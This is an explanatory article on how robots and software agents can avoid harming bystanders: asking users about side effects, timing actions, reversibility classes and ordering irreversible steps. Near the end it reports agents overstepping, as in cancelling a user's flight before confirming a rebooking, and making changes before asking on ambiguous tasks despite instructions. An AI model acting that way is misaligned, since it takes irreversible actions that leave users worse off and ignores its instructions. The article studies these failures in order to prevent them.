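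In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest path crosses a clean carpet. Other paths require opening a door, and some of these also require moving a box that might hold something fragile. The user has said nothing about carpets, boxes or doors, and would find it tedious to answer a question about each one.

The robot first drops questions about features that its best plan would leave unchanged whatever the answers. This rules out one of the boxes and one of the doors, which the robot would have no reason to touch even with permission.

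If the user will answer only a few questions, the robot picks those with the smallest *maximum regret*, the most it could lose by having asked the wrong thing. Suppose a permitted route takes 10 minutes, a route over the carpet takes 4, and a route through a door takes 7, and the robot may ask only once, about either the carpet or the door. If it asks about the door and the answer is no, it may have missed the carpet route and lost 6 minutes. If it asks about the carpet and the answer is no, it has lost at most the 3 minutes the door would have saved, so it asks about the carpet.

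Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each. The method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time. Its lead over simpler methods was largest when ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four of them.

Sometimes the robot has no permitted plan to start with. A follow-up paper by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, aims to minimize the number of questions the robot asks before it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

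Refusing to change a feature means capping the chance of changing it at zero. That works for carpets and doors, which a robot can reliably avoid, but not for the drone, because every flight has some chance of hurting someone. The method also records only whether the user minds a change, not how much.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) addresses severity as well as where and how to ask for feedback. The robot groups similar situations and asks most often in the groups where recent answers have corrected it most. It then chooses a form of question, such as asking a person to approve an action, correct it, rank two actions, or demonstrate a safe one. It bases this choice on how informative each form has been, how much effort it takes, and how likely the person is to respond.

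In four simulated tasks, this method reduced side effects at least as well as the alternatives. In a city-navigation task, the average cost of reaching the goal rose from 36 for a robot that ignored side effects to 49, close to the 51 of a robot that knew all the penalties in advance. In a task with breakable vases, it rose from 36 to 63, well above the informed robot's 54. The simulated people always answered accurately, but real people will not. The designers also had to choose how much weight to give side effects. They added a penalty of 5 for a mild side effect and 10 for a severe one to the cost of the task.

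The kind of feedback a robot asks for affects what it can learn. In the experiments by Saisubramanian and colleagues, corrections taught the robot quickly but required someone to watch it constantly. Demonstrations took less supervision, but the robot learned nothing about situations the demonstrator never entered, and it could not tell mild side effects from severe ones.

No form of feedback helps much if the robot cannot perceive what the person objects to. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed puddles and pedestrians from a simulated car's description of its surroundings, leaving only its speed to learn from, the car became worse at avoiding splashes. The same speed drew approval on a dry road and disapproval beside a puddle, and the car could no longer tell the two situations apart.

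## Choosing when to act

The drone in the earlier example could leave at noon or at 21:00, but most systems have more times to choose from. A loaded drone on a clinic's roof can take off now, in a minute, or the minute after that. Waiting is an action with its own drawbacks and consequences, so the system can compare it with leaving just as it compares two routes.

### What a wait can achieve

Waiting may expose fewer bystanders to harm, because a market empties at closing time and a playground when the bell rings. An army does the same when it strikes a factory at night, after the workers have gone home. The system needs to forecast whether a crowd will shrink or grow, because a crowd that is still growing is a reason to leave at once.

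Waiting may also improve the system's information, but waiting for information makes sense only if some possible finding would change the plan. Suppose a drone can land at either of two sites. Ten people are standing at one and nobody is at the other, but the drone has no data on which is which. If it lands immediately, its expected exposure is five people at either site. If it waits for one camera image, it can choose the empty site, even though nobody has moved. If five people were standing at each site, the image wouldn't help, because the drone would expose five people wherever it landed.

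Finally, waiting gives other people time to act. Bystanders who hear a warning can walk away, and a supervisor can cancel the action. Suppose an email agent holds every message for ten minutes before sending it, one message in 200 has a serious mistake, and the user catches half of these. The delay then stops one bad message for every 400 the agent writes. If the user never checks the outbox, it stops none. The delay also has to be long enough for people to respond. In the earlier example of Bob's driverless car, an alert 8 seconds before the collision would have come too late for him to take over.

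How a system should behave while it waits depends on why it is waiting. A drone waiting for a crowd to thin should keep counting people. If it is waiting for an image, it should leave once the image arrives and shows a safe site. If it is waiting for objections, it has to make sure people know it is about to act, and there is no point in waiting after the time for objecting has passed.

### What a wait costs

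While the system waits, blood samples deteriorate, and the laboratory may close at 22:00. The wind may also rise and make flying impossible for the rest of the day. A discount factor reduces the value of later rewards, even when the delay hurts nobody.

Delay can also endanger bystanders. A robot on its way to close a leaking gas valve protects the neighbours by hurrying, even if the street is crowded. Where a system waits matters too. A drone that hovers over a market until the crowd leaves could crash into the people below. Ten minutes of hovering over the noon crowd adds as much risk as flying across the market at noon. The drone could wait on a clinic's roof without endangering anyone.

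### When to stop looking

A system may have to decide how long to wait without being able to predict when the path will be clear. In a hypothetical case, the drone's route crosses a footpath, and a camera counts the people on it. Exposure is the average number of people on the path during the crossing, so it need not be a whole number. At each look, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, regardless of earlier counts. The operator would accept an extra 0.2 exposed people to avoid one look, so each look, including the first, adds a penalty of 0.2.

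The penalty weight from the weighted rule converts the delay from a look into an equivalent number of exposed people. Suppose a look delays the delivery enough to lose 0.02 points of goal value, the penalty weight is 100,000 points per casualty, and each exposed person adds a one-in-a-million chance of a casualty. Exposing one person then carries a penalty of 0.1 points, so the loss from one look equals the penalty for exposing 0.2 people.

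The best policy is to leave as soon as the exposure is at or below some threshold N. At exactly N, leaving and looking again are equally good. The chance that the next look finds fewer than N people is N/10, and when it does, the improvement is N/2 on average. If it finds more than N, the drone can look yet again, with the same prospects as before. The expected gain from one more look is therefore N/10 × N/2, or N²/20, and at the threshold this gain equals the price of the look:

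N²/20 = 0.2, so N = 2

The drone leaves when two or fewer people are exposed. One look in five meets this condition, so the drone looks five times on average. Each look adds a penalty of 0.2, for an average penalty of 1. When the drone leaves, between 0 and 2 people are exposed, or 1 on average, which brings the total to 2. A drone that always left after the first look would add a penalty of only 0.2 but expose five people on average, for a total of 5.2.

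| Threshold | Average number of looks | Price of looking | Average exposure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10 (always leave at once) | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 5.2 |

A threshold that is twice or half the ideal one raises the total only from 2 to 2.5, so the designer can be somewhat wrong about how much each look adds to the total. An extremely cautious drone that waits for 0.5 people or fewer raises the total to 4.25, which loses most of the benefit of waiting.

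For any penalty c per look, the threshold is √(20c). If the penalty quadruples, the threshold only doubles, from 2 to 4. If the penalty is 5 or more, the drone should leave after the first look, whatever it finds.

Five looks is the average wait, and some waits will be much longer. The drone has an 11% chance (0.8 to the power 10) of still being on the roof after ten looks.

The rule also assumes that the crowd changes between looks and that the drone knows the range of possible counts. If the looks are a second apart, the camera will mostly count the same people again, so the drone should wait long enough between looks for the crowd to change. If a street festival raises the range to between 5 and 15, a drone with a threshold of 2 will never leave.

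### Deadlines and trends

A deadline makes the drone less selective. Suppose it can look at most five times and has to leave after the fifth look. If it gets that far, it will pay 0.2 for the look and expose five people on average, so the expected total from that point is 5.2. At the fourth look, it should therefore leave if 5.2 or fewer people are exposed. Earlier thresholds follow by working backwards. If V is the expected total from the next look onwards, then the expected total from the present look onwards is

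0.2 + V − V²/20

| Look | Leave if the exposure is at or below |
|---|---|
| First | 3.04 |
| Second | 3.43 |
| Third | 4.05 |
| Fourth | 5.2 |
| Fifth | any number |

The drone may accept a crowd at the fourth look that it would have refused at the first, because it has fewer chances left to find a better moment. The expected total is 2.78 with the deadline and 2 without one.

In about 13% of cases the drone reaches the fifth look and has to depart no matter how many people are on the path, sometimes nearly ten. The designer can avoid this by letting it cancel the flight. If the operator considers a cancelled flight as bad as exposing six people, the drone cancels when the last look finds more than six. With this option, the drone is also more likely to wait at earlier looks, since the threshold for departing at the fourth look drops from 5.2 to 4.4.

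When exposure is rising, acting early can be better than waiting. Suppose the path is filling up, so that the range is 0 to 10 people at the first look, 1 to 11 at the second, and continues to rise by one at each look. Delaying the flight by one look now carries the usual penalty of 0.2 plus one more exposed person. The threshold at the first look solves N²/20 = 1.2, which gives 4.9, and it rises by one at each later look. A drone that kept to the "two or fewer" rule and had not left by the second look would almost certainly never leave, because the path would always have at least two people on it from the third look onwards. If the range rose by 4.8 or more per look, the drone should leave after the first look whatever it found.

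The same calculation applies when delay does harm. If a gas leak does as much damage between one look and the next as exposing one more person would, the robot should add 1 to the penalty for each look.

When exposure falls predictably, the system should wait as long as the next drop will be larger than the penalty for looking again. If a market is emptying and the successive counts will be 8, 5, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.4, the drone should leave at 1.5, because looking again would add a penalty of 0.2 and reduce exposure by only 0.1.

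### Where people are at each hour

All these calculations need data on how exposure changes over time. Most studies of the risk from falling drones have used census data. The two Seoul studies compared residential figures with the city's hourly counts of people. They marked airspace as restricted wherever the risk of a death on the ground was above one in ten million per flight hour. Both assumed a 1.1 kg drone and about 30 failures per million flight hours.

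*Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* compares Jung, a commercial district, with Mapo, a residential one, for a drone flying at 20 metres. *Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace* covers only Jung, with the drone at 30 metres. The table gives the share of each district's airspace that was restricted.

| Population figures | Jung, 20 m | Mapo, 20 m | Jung, 30 m |
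|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 2.58% | 14.15% | 4.84% |
| People present, 03:00–04:00 | 2.32% | 15.38% | 6.59% |
| People present, 13:00–14:00 | 36.07% | 12.33% | 8.91% |

In the 20-metre analysis, an operator relying on residential data would miss more than 90% of the airspace over Jung that was too risky in the early afternoon. The time of day made little difference in Mapo.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the 30-metre analysis, the restricted share of Jung ranged only from 5.56% to 9.04% over the day, whereas in the 20-metre analysis it ranged from 2.02% to 36.61%. Both analyses used the same failure rate, risk limit and assumed 8–10% chance that a hit would be fatal. The restricted share can jump when many places are just under the risk limit, so small changes in a model's settings may greatly affect it. A fifteenfold increase in restricted airspace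 also does not mean that the risk at any one place rose fifteenfold.

The results for Mapo at night are also doubtful because both models measure shelter by the share of the ground that buildings cover, which is the same at every hour. A resident asleep indoors at 03:00 therefore counts as no better protected than one walking outside at 13:00. This probably explains why Mapo appears slightly more dangerous at night. A 1.1 kg drone is unlikely to come through a roof, so the real risk is probably lower at night.

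In *Population Density Estimation for Dynamic Ground Risk Assessment of Drone Operations*, Pang, Hu and colleagues used the number of passengers entering and leaving Singapore's metro stations each hour to estimate hourly exposure to drone flights. At a station in an industrial area, the hourly peak fell from about 25,000 passengers on weekdays to about 5,000 at weekends. In their model, risk is proportional to the number of people nearby, so moving a flight over that area from a weekday peak to a weekend peak would cut the risk by about 80%.

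In the same study, a program trained to predict the counts explained about 91% of the variation on weekdays but only 79% at weekends, which are quieter but harder to forecast because people travel less regularly. In the business and shopping districts, its predictions were too low for most of the day. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because a system relying on them could act when more people are nearby than it expects.

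Station counts measure movement, so an office worker who arrives at 08:00 and leaves at 18:00 is counted at those times but not at noon. That may not matter much for a small drone, because the worker is indoors at noon and on the street near the station at about the times they are counted. Pilko, Sobester and colleagues (2023) avoid relying on any one such count in *Spatiotemporal ground risk mapping for uncrewed aircraft systems operations* by assigning shares of the population to the activities people usually do at a given hour.

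Casualty totals by the hour can mislead a planner because far fewer people travel at night. According to the Road Safety Foundation's *Time, and its impact on road casualties*, deaths and serious injuries on Britain's roads in 2022–2024 averaged fewer than 2 an hour between midnight and 07:00, and 6.6 an hour between 17:00 and 18:00. To judge whether a driverless van would endanger fewer people at 03:00, a delivery company would need the number of casualties per trip or per mile at that hour, rather than the total.

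### Credit for flying at a quiet hour

Under European aviation rules, drone operators can face less strict safety requirements if they fly when fewer people are below. For riskier flights, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a method that gives each operation a *ground risk class*, a number that increases with the size and speed of the aircraft and the density of people below. Each tenfold increase in density generally adds one point. A higher class generally brings stricter safety requirements, and if the class is above 7, the operator has to change the plan or seek approval through another procedure.

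EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) lets an operator subtract one point for restricting the place and time of the flight so that about 90% fewer people are at risk, or two points for about 99% fewer. One of its examples is flying over a market square "when it is not crowded". In the invented drone example, moving the market flight from noon to 21:00 reduced the casualties per crash by 95%. If that drop came entirely from fewer people being in the market, the operator could subtract only one point.

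The operator can use live or historical data on where people are. To claim one point, it needs supporting evidence, such as a survey. For two points, the national authority or an independent body must validate the claim. Operators cannot count the same advantage twice. If an operator claims extra credit because more people are under a roof at night, it cannot also claim that fewer people are in the area. EASA is cautious about arguments based only on how briefly people are exposed. An authority may accept them case by case, but it should consider how the risks add up. A drone that spends ten seconds over a square adds little risk on one flight, but 360 such flights a day put it above the square for an hour.

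*M1B*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's (CAA) guidance on restricting where and when flights take place, uses the same 90% and 99% thresholds. These thresholds give the operator an incentive to wait only if waiting reduces the risk enough to reach one of them. Waiting until 80% of the crowd has gone prevents 80% of the expected casualties but generally earns no credit, whereas a penalty weight would reward every reduction.

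The credit also depends on the population density figure the operator starts from. The CAA's *Determining Population Density* (2026) warns that census data can mislead for city centres, beaches and event venues. It suggests satellite-based estimates for longer routes through mixed areas. These estimates are averages over 24 hours, so they partly correct the census bias towards places where people sleep, but they don't show how density differs between noon and midnight.

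Raffles Place, in Singapore's central business district, is an extreme example of the problem. Pang and colleagues give its census density as 316 people per square kilometre, which would put it in the same band on EASA's scale as an area of homes and small businesses on large plots. An operator starting from that figure could fly over the district at lunchtime without claiming any credit. EASA lets authorities correct the map where it is probably wrong. They can then allow a reduction of more than two points for flying when the district is empty.

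### Turbines that stop for eagles

A wind turbine generates the most electricity by running continuously, so its control system has to choose when to pause rather than when to run. The bystanders are birds, which usually move on quickly, so each pause loses fairly little electricity.

At the Top of the World wind farm in Wyoming, cameras detect flying objects, and a program called IdentiFlight decides whether each one is an eagle and which turbines to stop. Its stopping rule uses two imaginary cylinders around each turbine, which had radii of 150 and 350 metres for most of the study period. The system stopped a turbine whenever a bird entered the inner cylinder and the system was at least 90% confident that it was an eagle. It never stopped a turbine for a bird outside the outer cylinder. When a bird was between the two, the system used the bird's speed and direction to estimate how soon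 it could hit the turbine, and ordered a stop if that was less than 10 seconds, a threshold later raised to 15.

McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2021), in *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines*, compared eagle deaths before and after the system was installed at the Top of the World wind farm. Their control was a wind farm 15 kilometres away that had no such system. After correcting for carcasses that searchers had missed, they estimated that deaths fell by 63% at Top of the World and rose by 113% at the control site. If deaths would otherwise have risen by the same proportion at both sites, the system reduced them by 82% (95% confidence interval 75% to 89%).

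Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, estimated the reduction at 50%, with an interval from −159% to 89%. At the lower end, deaths would have more than doubled. They objected that the original study compared an average over four years with a single later year, as if deaths did not vary from year to year. The study also assumed that the change at the control site would have been repeated exactly at the other site, and the size of that change depended heavily on the date chosen to divide "before" from "after". The data omitted 7 of the 42 reported deaths.

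In *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations, and disregards realities*, McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2023) replied that the missing carcasses did not meet the study's criteria because searchers had found them by chance or outside the search areas. They also pointed out that the reanalysis left out the control site, and reported that the results again supported the system when the site was included.

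The same team had published a more careful analysis a year before this exchange appeared in print. *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2022) excluded the year the system was being installed, added data from 2020, and compared 66 turbines of the same model at each site. The team estimated a reduction of 85%, but with an interval from 12% to 100%, and acknowledged that the intervals in the first study had been too narrow.

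The interval is wide because few eagles were involved. Searchers found 18 carcasses at Top of the World in the four years before installation and 2 in the 16 and a half months after it. At the control site, they found 7 and 4 in the same periods. If eagles had kept dying at the old rate at Top of the World, the expected number of carcasses in the later period would have been about six. By a simple calculation, searchers would then find two or fewer by chance about one time in twenty, and somewhat more often if the death rate varies from year to year.

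Much of the dispute is about the evidence from the control site. At Top of the World, the 2022 estimates of yearly deaths, which allow for missed carcasses, fell from 4.48 to 1.54, or about 66%. The 85% figure depends on assuming that deaths there would otherwise have doubled, as they apparently did at the control site, but the evidence for that doubling is only 11 carcasses. Searchers also visited the control site less often in the later period. The system probably saved eagles, but these data do not establish how many. Huso and Dalthorp reasonably called for several more years of data from several sites, and McClure and colleagues also asked for tests elsewhere and over longer periods.

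The amount of electricity lost to the pauses is also uncertain. IdentiFlight often mistakes other large birds for eagles. In other work by the same team, only 29.5% of the birds that the system classified as eagles and that came within 150 metres of a turbine entered the space swept by the blades. A rule that stops the turbine for every such bird will therefore usually stop it for one that would have missed the blades anyway. A smaller inner cylinder would save electricity but leave less time to slow the blades for the birds that do fly into them. McClure and colleagues had no figures for how often the turbines stopped for other species during the study, so they could not calculate how much electricity the wind farm lost for each eagle it saved.

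## Choosing how to act

A system that can't wait for a market to empty may still be able to protect shoppers by taking another route, using a different tool or changing the order of its steps. To choose well, it needs information about what makes an action harmful in some places but not others.

### When the same action does harm

A robot that spills water in a laboratory causes a minor nuisance, but the same spill in a frail person's home could lead to a bad fall. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) uses a similar example to show that harm depends on context. Harm also depends on scale, since a fleet of cars all running the same faulty program does more damage than one bad driver.

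Suppose a robot mops ten hospital corridors, and a patient is about to walk down one of them. If the robot's map shows only which floors are dirty, it cannot tell that corridor from the others, just as the simulated car that could not perceive puddles could not tell wet roads from dry ones. The robot can mop all ten and endanger the patient, or mop none and leave nine floors dirty unnecessarily. A higher penalty for falls would only make it switch from mopping all the corridors to mopping none. If the map also shows where people are, the robot can mop the other nine corridors and come back later for the tenth.

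*AURA-Eval* (2026), an evaluation of software agents, lists three factors that often determine whether an action is safe: who or what it affects, what its consequences are, and whether anyone can still intervene. For example, a user can correct a draft email but not a sent one, even if the words are the same. For robots, the properties of objects also matter, because a dish that is safe in an oven may be dangerous in a microwave.

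Judging each action on its own may not be enough to make a plan safe. *CAPSafe* (2026) tested models on single actions and on long plans, and those that recognised hazards well in single actions did not necessarily produce safe plans. One likely reason is that a hazard can depend on two steps that are far apart in the plan. For example, a robot can safely light a stove if it stays in the kitchen, but the lit stove becomes a hazard if the robot later leaves without turning it off.

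To test whether an agent takes account of its surroundings, researchers can change the surroundings while keeping the instruction the same. *OSGuard* (2026) does this with ordinary computer tasks. It alters the state of the computer so that a plausible action becomes unsafe, but always leaves a safe way to finish the task. An agent that passes the original task will fail the altered one if it follows the same routine.

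### Leaving other people's goals within reach

A system that perceives its surroundings in detail still needs a way to identify which changes matter to others. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) propose comparing what other agents could do before the system acted with what they can do afterwards. Among the plans that reach its goal, the system should prefer those that leave other agents able to achieve their goals and carry out their plans.

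They work in *classical planning*, which describes the world as a list of facts, each true or false, such as "the screwdriver is in the drawer". An action requires some facts to be true and makes others true or false. The goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end, and a plan is any sequence of actions that makes them so. Klassen and colleagues define three kinds of side effect:

- A *fluent side effect* is a changed fact that the goal did not call for ("fluent" is the technical word for a fact that can change).
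- A *goal side effect* occurs when another agent could have reached some goal before the plan and cannot reach it afterwards.
- A *policy side effect* occurs when another agent's own way of reaching a goal stops working, even if some other way remains.

If a robot finishes its job still holding the only screwdriver, just one or two facts about the world have changed, but nobody else can do anything that requires a screwdriver.

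To compare plans by their goal side effects, the designer lists goals that other agents might have and gives each one a weight *w*. The score of a plan is

score = Σ w(goal, agent) × blocked(goal, agent)

where "blocked" is 1 if the agent can no longer reach the goal after the plan and 0 if it can. The lowest score is best. If the weights are the probabilities that each goal is the next one somebody pursues, the score is the chance that the next agent finds its goal blocked. A designer who wants to preserve people's freedom to choose can instead weight goals by importance, including goals that nobody is expected to pursue.

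In one example, a robot truck has to reach a factory in an area where a beaver and a raccoon live. The truck leaves oil on every square it touches, and the animals cannot enter an oily square. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals. But it can clean as many as three squares on the way, and if it chooses them well, it blocks only the wood. This plan has one goal side effect, the blocked wood, and two policy side effects, because the raccoon also has to take a different route to the fountain.

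Suppose the next animal to move wants the fountain with probability 0.5, the tree with probability 0.3 and the wood with probability 0.2. The direct plan then scores 1 and the cleaning plan 0.2.

Minimising the number of changed facts does not help the animals. The ordinary plan changed 17 facts beyond the goal and the most conservative plan changed 13, but both blocked all three of the animals' goals. In another test problem, the most conservative plan changed two facts where the ordinary plan changed six, yet it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan left open.

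The table adds up the results for the ten distinct problems that Klassen and colleagues tested. They did not report every combination.

| What the planner minimised | Others' plans broken (of 52) | Others' goals blocked (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond reaching the goal | 40 | 6 |
| Changed facts | 33 | 4 |
| Broken plans | 11 | – |
| Blocked goals | – | 1 |

The test problems were chosen because agents could easily get in each other's way in them, so the totals do not show how much the method would help elsewhere. In seven of the ten problems, the ordinary plan blocked no goals.

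An ordinary planner can find the best plan if the problem is rewritten. After reaching the system's goal, the planner must go through every other goal on the list. For each one, it either finds a way for the other agent to reach the goal, which adds no penalty, or takes a penalty equal to the goal's weight. The solution with the lowest total penalty is therefore the plan that blocks the least. Finding it takes much longer because the planner must also plan for everyone else. An ordinary plan took about half a second to find, while plans that protected other goals took between 14 and 97 seconds.

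This calculation doesn't penalize the system's own actions, so the truck would take any detour that keeps one more goal achievable. That is fine if the truck has no other tasks. An operator who cares about delay would have to add a penalty for each action, and would again have to choose its weight.

The method protects only the goals on the list. If a car splashes a pedestrian, she can still reach her office, so the car causes no goal side effect unless the designer listed "arrive in dry clothes". Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot could even disrupt unlisted goals more in order to preserve the listed ones. But because the method considers other agents' abilities, it catches some harms that relative reachability, an impact measure based on what the system itself can still bring about, would miss. For example, if a tall robot puts a tool on a high shelf, the robot can still reach it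 but shorter people cannot.

Klassen and colleagues also assume that the others act only after the system has finished. When several systems act at once, harm can come from a combination of actions that are harmless separately. For example, a delivery robot can block one of a building's two exits without trapping anyone, unless another robot is blocking the other exit. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) deals with such cases by adding a supervising program that penalises the joint effect and divides the penalty among the systems, so that each can plan separately.

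### Changing the surroundings first

Sometimes every plan does some harm because of how the surroundings are arranged. If a rug covers the whole floor, a robot cannot push a dirty box across the room without soiling the rug. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) suggest that a person alter the room and let the robot carry on as before. A sheet over the rug protects it even if the robot has no information about rugs.

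In their procedure, the robot first shows the user some sample routes. The user estimates the damage and picks the alteration with the highest value of

reduction in damage − cost of the alteration

The robot then makes a new plan for the altered room. If it can no longer do its task, or its performance drops by more than an agreed amount, the user tries something else.

The simulation deducted 5 each time the box was pushed over the rug, 0.2 per unit of the rug's area for covering it with a protective sheet, and 0.4 per unit for removing it. For a rug of 10 units, the sheet would have a net benefit of 5 − 2 = 3 and removal 5 − 4 = 1, so the user should choose the sheet. For a rug of 30 units, the deduction for the sheet would be 6, which is more than the deduction for one crossing but less than for two.

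By the same arithmetic, an alteration is more worthwhile when it protects against many systems at once. In a driving simulation, filling a pothole carried a penalty of 2 units, the same as a car hitting a shallow pothole at speed. Filling a shallow pothole therefore gains nothing if only one car would hit it, but gains 18 units if ten would.

The safest changes affect only things the robot's plan does not depend on, so the robot behaves as before and its designers do not have to test it again. Moving the rug out of the robot's path is one such change, but the rug will get dirty if the robot later takes a path that crosses it. Covering or removing the rug protects it whichever path the robot takes.

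In the box-pushing simulation, five sample routes were enough for the user to choose an alteration that prevented the damage, even when every route crossed the rug. Simply telling the robot which of its actions were bad worked poorly. Unless the robot generalised from the corrections, it replaced a forbidden action with another that could be just as harmful, and did about as badly as a robot given no feedback.

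Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people about whether they would make such alterations. Of 180 respondents in each survey, 74% would put down a protective sheet for a household robot and 92.5% would fit a pothole sensor to a driverless car. Of those, more than 60% would pay for the item themselves, at $10 for the sheet and $50 for the sensor. These respondents were considering changes that would protect their own floors or make their own rides smoother. Bystanders who get no benefit from a robot may object to accommodating it. If a drone operator fences off part of a market to create a safe landing site, exposure falls immediately, but the shoppers and stallholders have to put up with the fence.

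The method also requires someone to notice the damage and know how to prevent it. Its designers limit it to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, and the same limit applies to the slack rule.

### Which steps can be undone

When a system is unsure how an action will affect others, it can start with actions it can undo. In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state. *POLAR* (2026), a safety system for software agents, treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Before a person approves an action, POLAR shows them the steps that would undo it, so they can check whether the recovery is realistic.

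Software agents can mislead users into thinking that an agent's actions can be undone, because its beliefs can be. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent believes from what it has changed in the world. A program can always return the agent's beliefs to an earlier point by deleting the later part of its record, but this does not retrieve an email that the agent sent in the meantime.

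*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) sorts the actions of software agents into five classes and suggests how freely an agent may take each one.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell the user |
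| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible, as when an outsider has read a secret | Never act without explicit permission |

The class of an action depends on context. Even closing a browser tab may delete somebody's unfinished text. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened closed tabs, Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three browsers lost unsaved text from a rich-text editor. An agent therefore can't determine from the command "close tab" alone whether the loss would be permanent.

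Undoing an action can itself harm a bystander. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's work. A merge that compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Before undoing an action, a system should therefore check what others have done since.

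In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) class sending email as destructive, together with deleting data and paying money, because the recipients may already have read the message. Classing actions by their mechanism would get this wrong, since sending a message only adds an item to a mailbox, which looks like a small change. They trained small language models to read a record before changing it and to ask before any destructive action. The models learned to ask when using familiar tools, but those that had never seen these class labels partly tied the habit to the tools' names and lost much of it with new tools.

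Reversibility is only one part of the choice. An agent that turns off a hospital's ventilation for an hour can turn it back on, but patients may suffer in the meantime. Sending a thank-you letter is irreversible once someone has read it, but it harms nobody. Waghmare and Sufi therefore offer their classes to supplement judgements of severity and permission.

Their labels are also provisional. They drafted labels for 536 tools with the help of AI, and one author later reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher, partly because the reviewer counted more of each action's effects on outsiders.

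Asking about everything from R2 upwards would interrupt users often. Waghmare and Sufi applied a version of this rule to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs and found that it would have paused the agent about 1.6 times per run. Only 119 of the 770 runs in which the agent completed its task would have finished without a pause. People who have to approve that many steps may stop reading them.

### Doing the irreversible step last

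An agent can prevent harm by reordering the steps of a plan, without asking any extra questions. Suppose it has to move a children's party to a bigger hall. It must give up the old hall, which another group will take at once. It must also book the new hall, which fails one time in five, and get the caterer to change the address, which fails one time in ten. If the agent gives up the old hall first, the party has a 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% chance of ending up without a hall or without food. If it gives up the old hall last, and can cancel the new arrangements for free, the party can stay in the old hall if either of the other steps fails.

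Order still matters when two steps are both irreversible and each is useless without the other. Suppose step A fails 10% of the time, step B fails 50% of the time, and completing only one of them causes bystanders a loss L. If the agent tries A first, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × L = 0.45L. If it tries B first, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × L = 0.05L, one-ninth as much. When the loss is the same whichever step is completed alone, the agent should start with the step that is more likely to fail, because if that step fails, the agent can stop with neither completed.

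Language-model agents often act before checking whether they can complete the task. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Agents cancelled the flight, then found that no suitable seat existed and told the user that the rebooking had failed. The user was left with no flight. In a version of the task with contradictory rebooking instructions, seven of the 17 models tested cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction.

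*MemTX* (2026), a memory system for agents, uses a rule outside the model to block irreversible actions until the beliefs behind them are settled. For example, an agent that is still working out whether a customer qualifies for a refund cannot issue it but can continue with reversible steps. The rule works only if someone has correctly labeled each tool as reversible or irreversible.

Looking before acting, as is usually advised, can itself have consequences. Opening a message may notify the sender, and a laboratory test may use up the only sample. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested whether agents notice this in a game in which they read records and then travel back in time to change the past. Whatever they have read about can no longer be changed. In one story, a troupe needs a dragon head that may have been left off the van. If the agent looks at a photograph of the storeroom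 and sees the head still there, it can no longer go back and put the head on the van.

In time-travel games where it was better not to read a record, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read it 56% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 39%. Both models played almost perfectly when reading had no consequences. A note on every record warning that reading it could make some changes impossible cut these rates to 1% and 6%. A single reminder in the rules removed only a third to a half of the mistakes. These games are very different from office work, but the result suggests that a warning works best next to the action it concerns.

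### Asking when the request is unclear

Even a careful agent can harm someone if it misunderstands the request. Suppose it is right about the user's meaning with probability q, a wrong guess does harm H, and a question costs the user c. It should ask when

(1 − q) × H > c

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for asking a question and 100 for guessing wrong. It should ask unless it is at least 99% sure. If it could undo a wrong guess and lose only 2 points, it should ask only when it is less than 50% sure. So an equally unsure agent might ask before sending an email but not before saving a draft, which is easy to undo.

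In the office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, all 11 models were instructed to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous. They still made a change before asking in 38.8% of the runs on ambiguous tasks. In one task, the user wants "Alice's Q3 Plan email" forwarded, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. An agent that picks one without asking may send the wrong document to an outsider.

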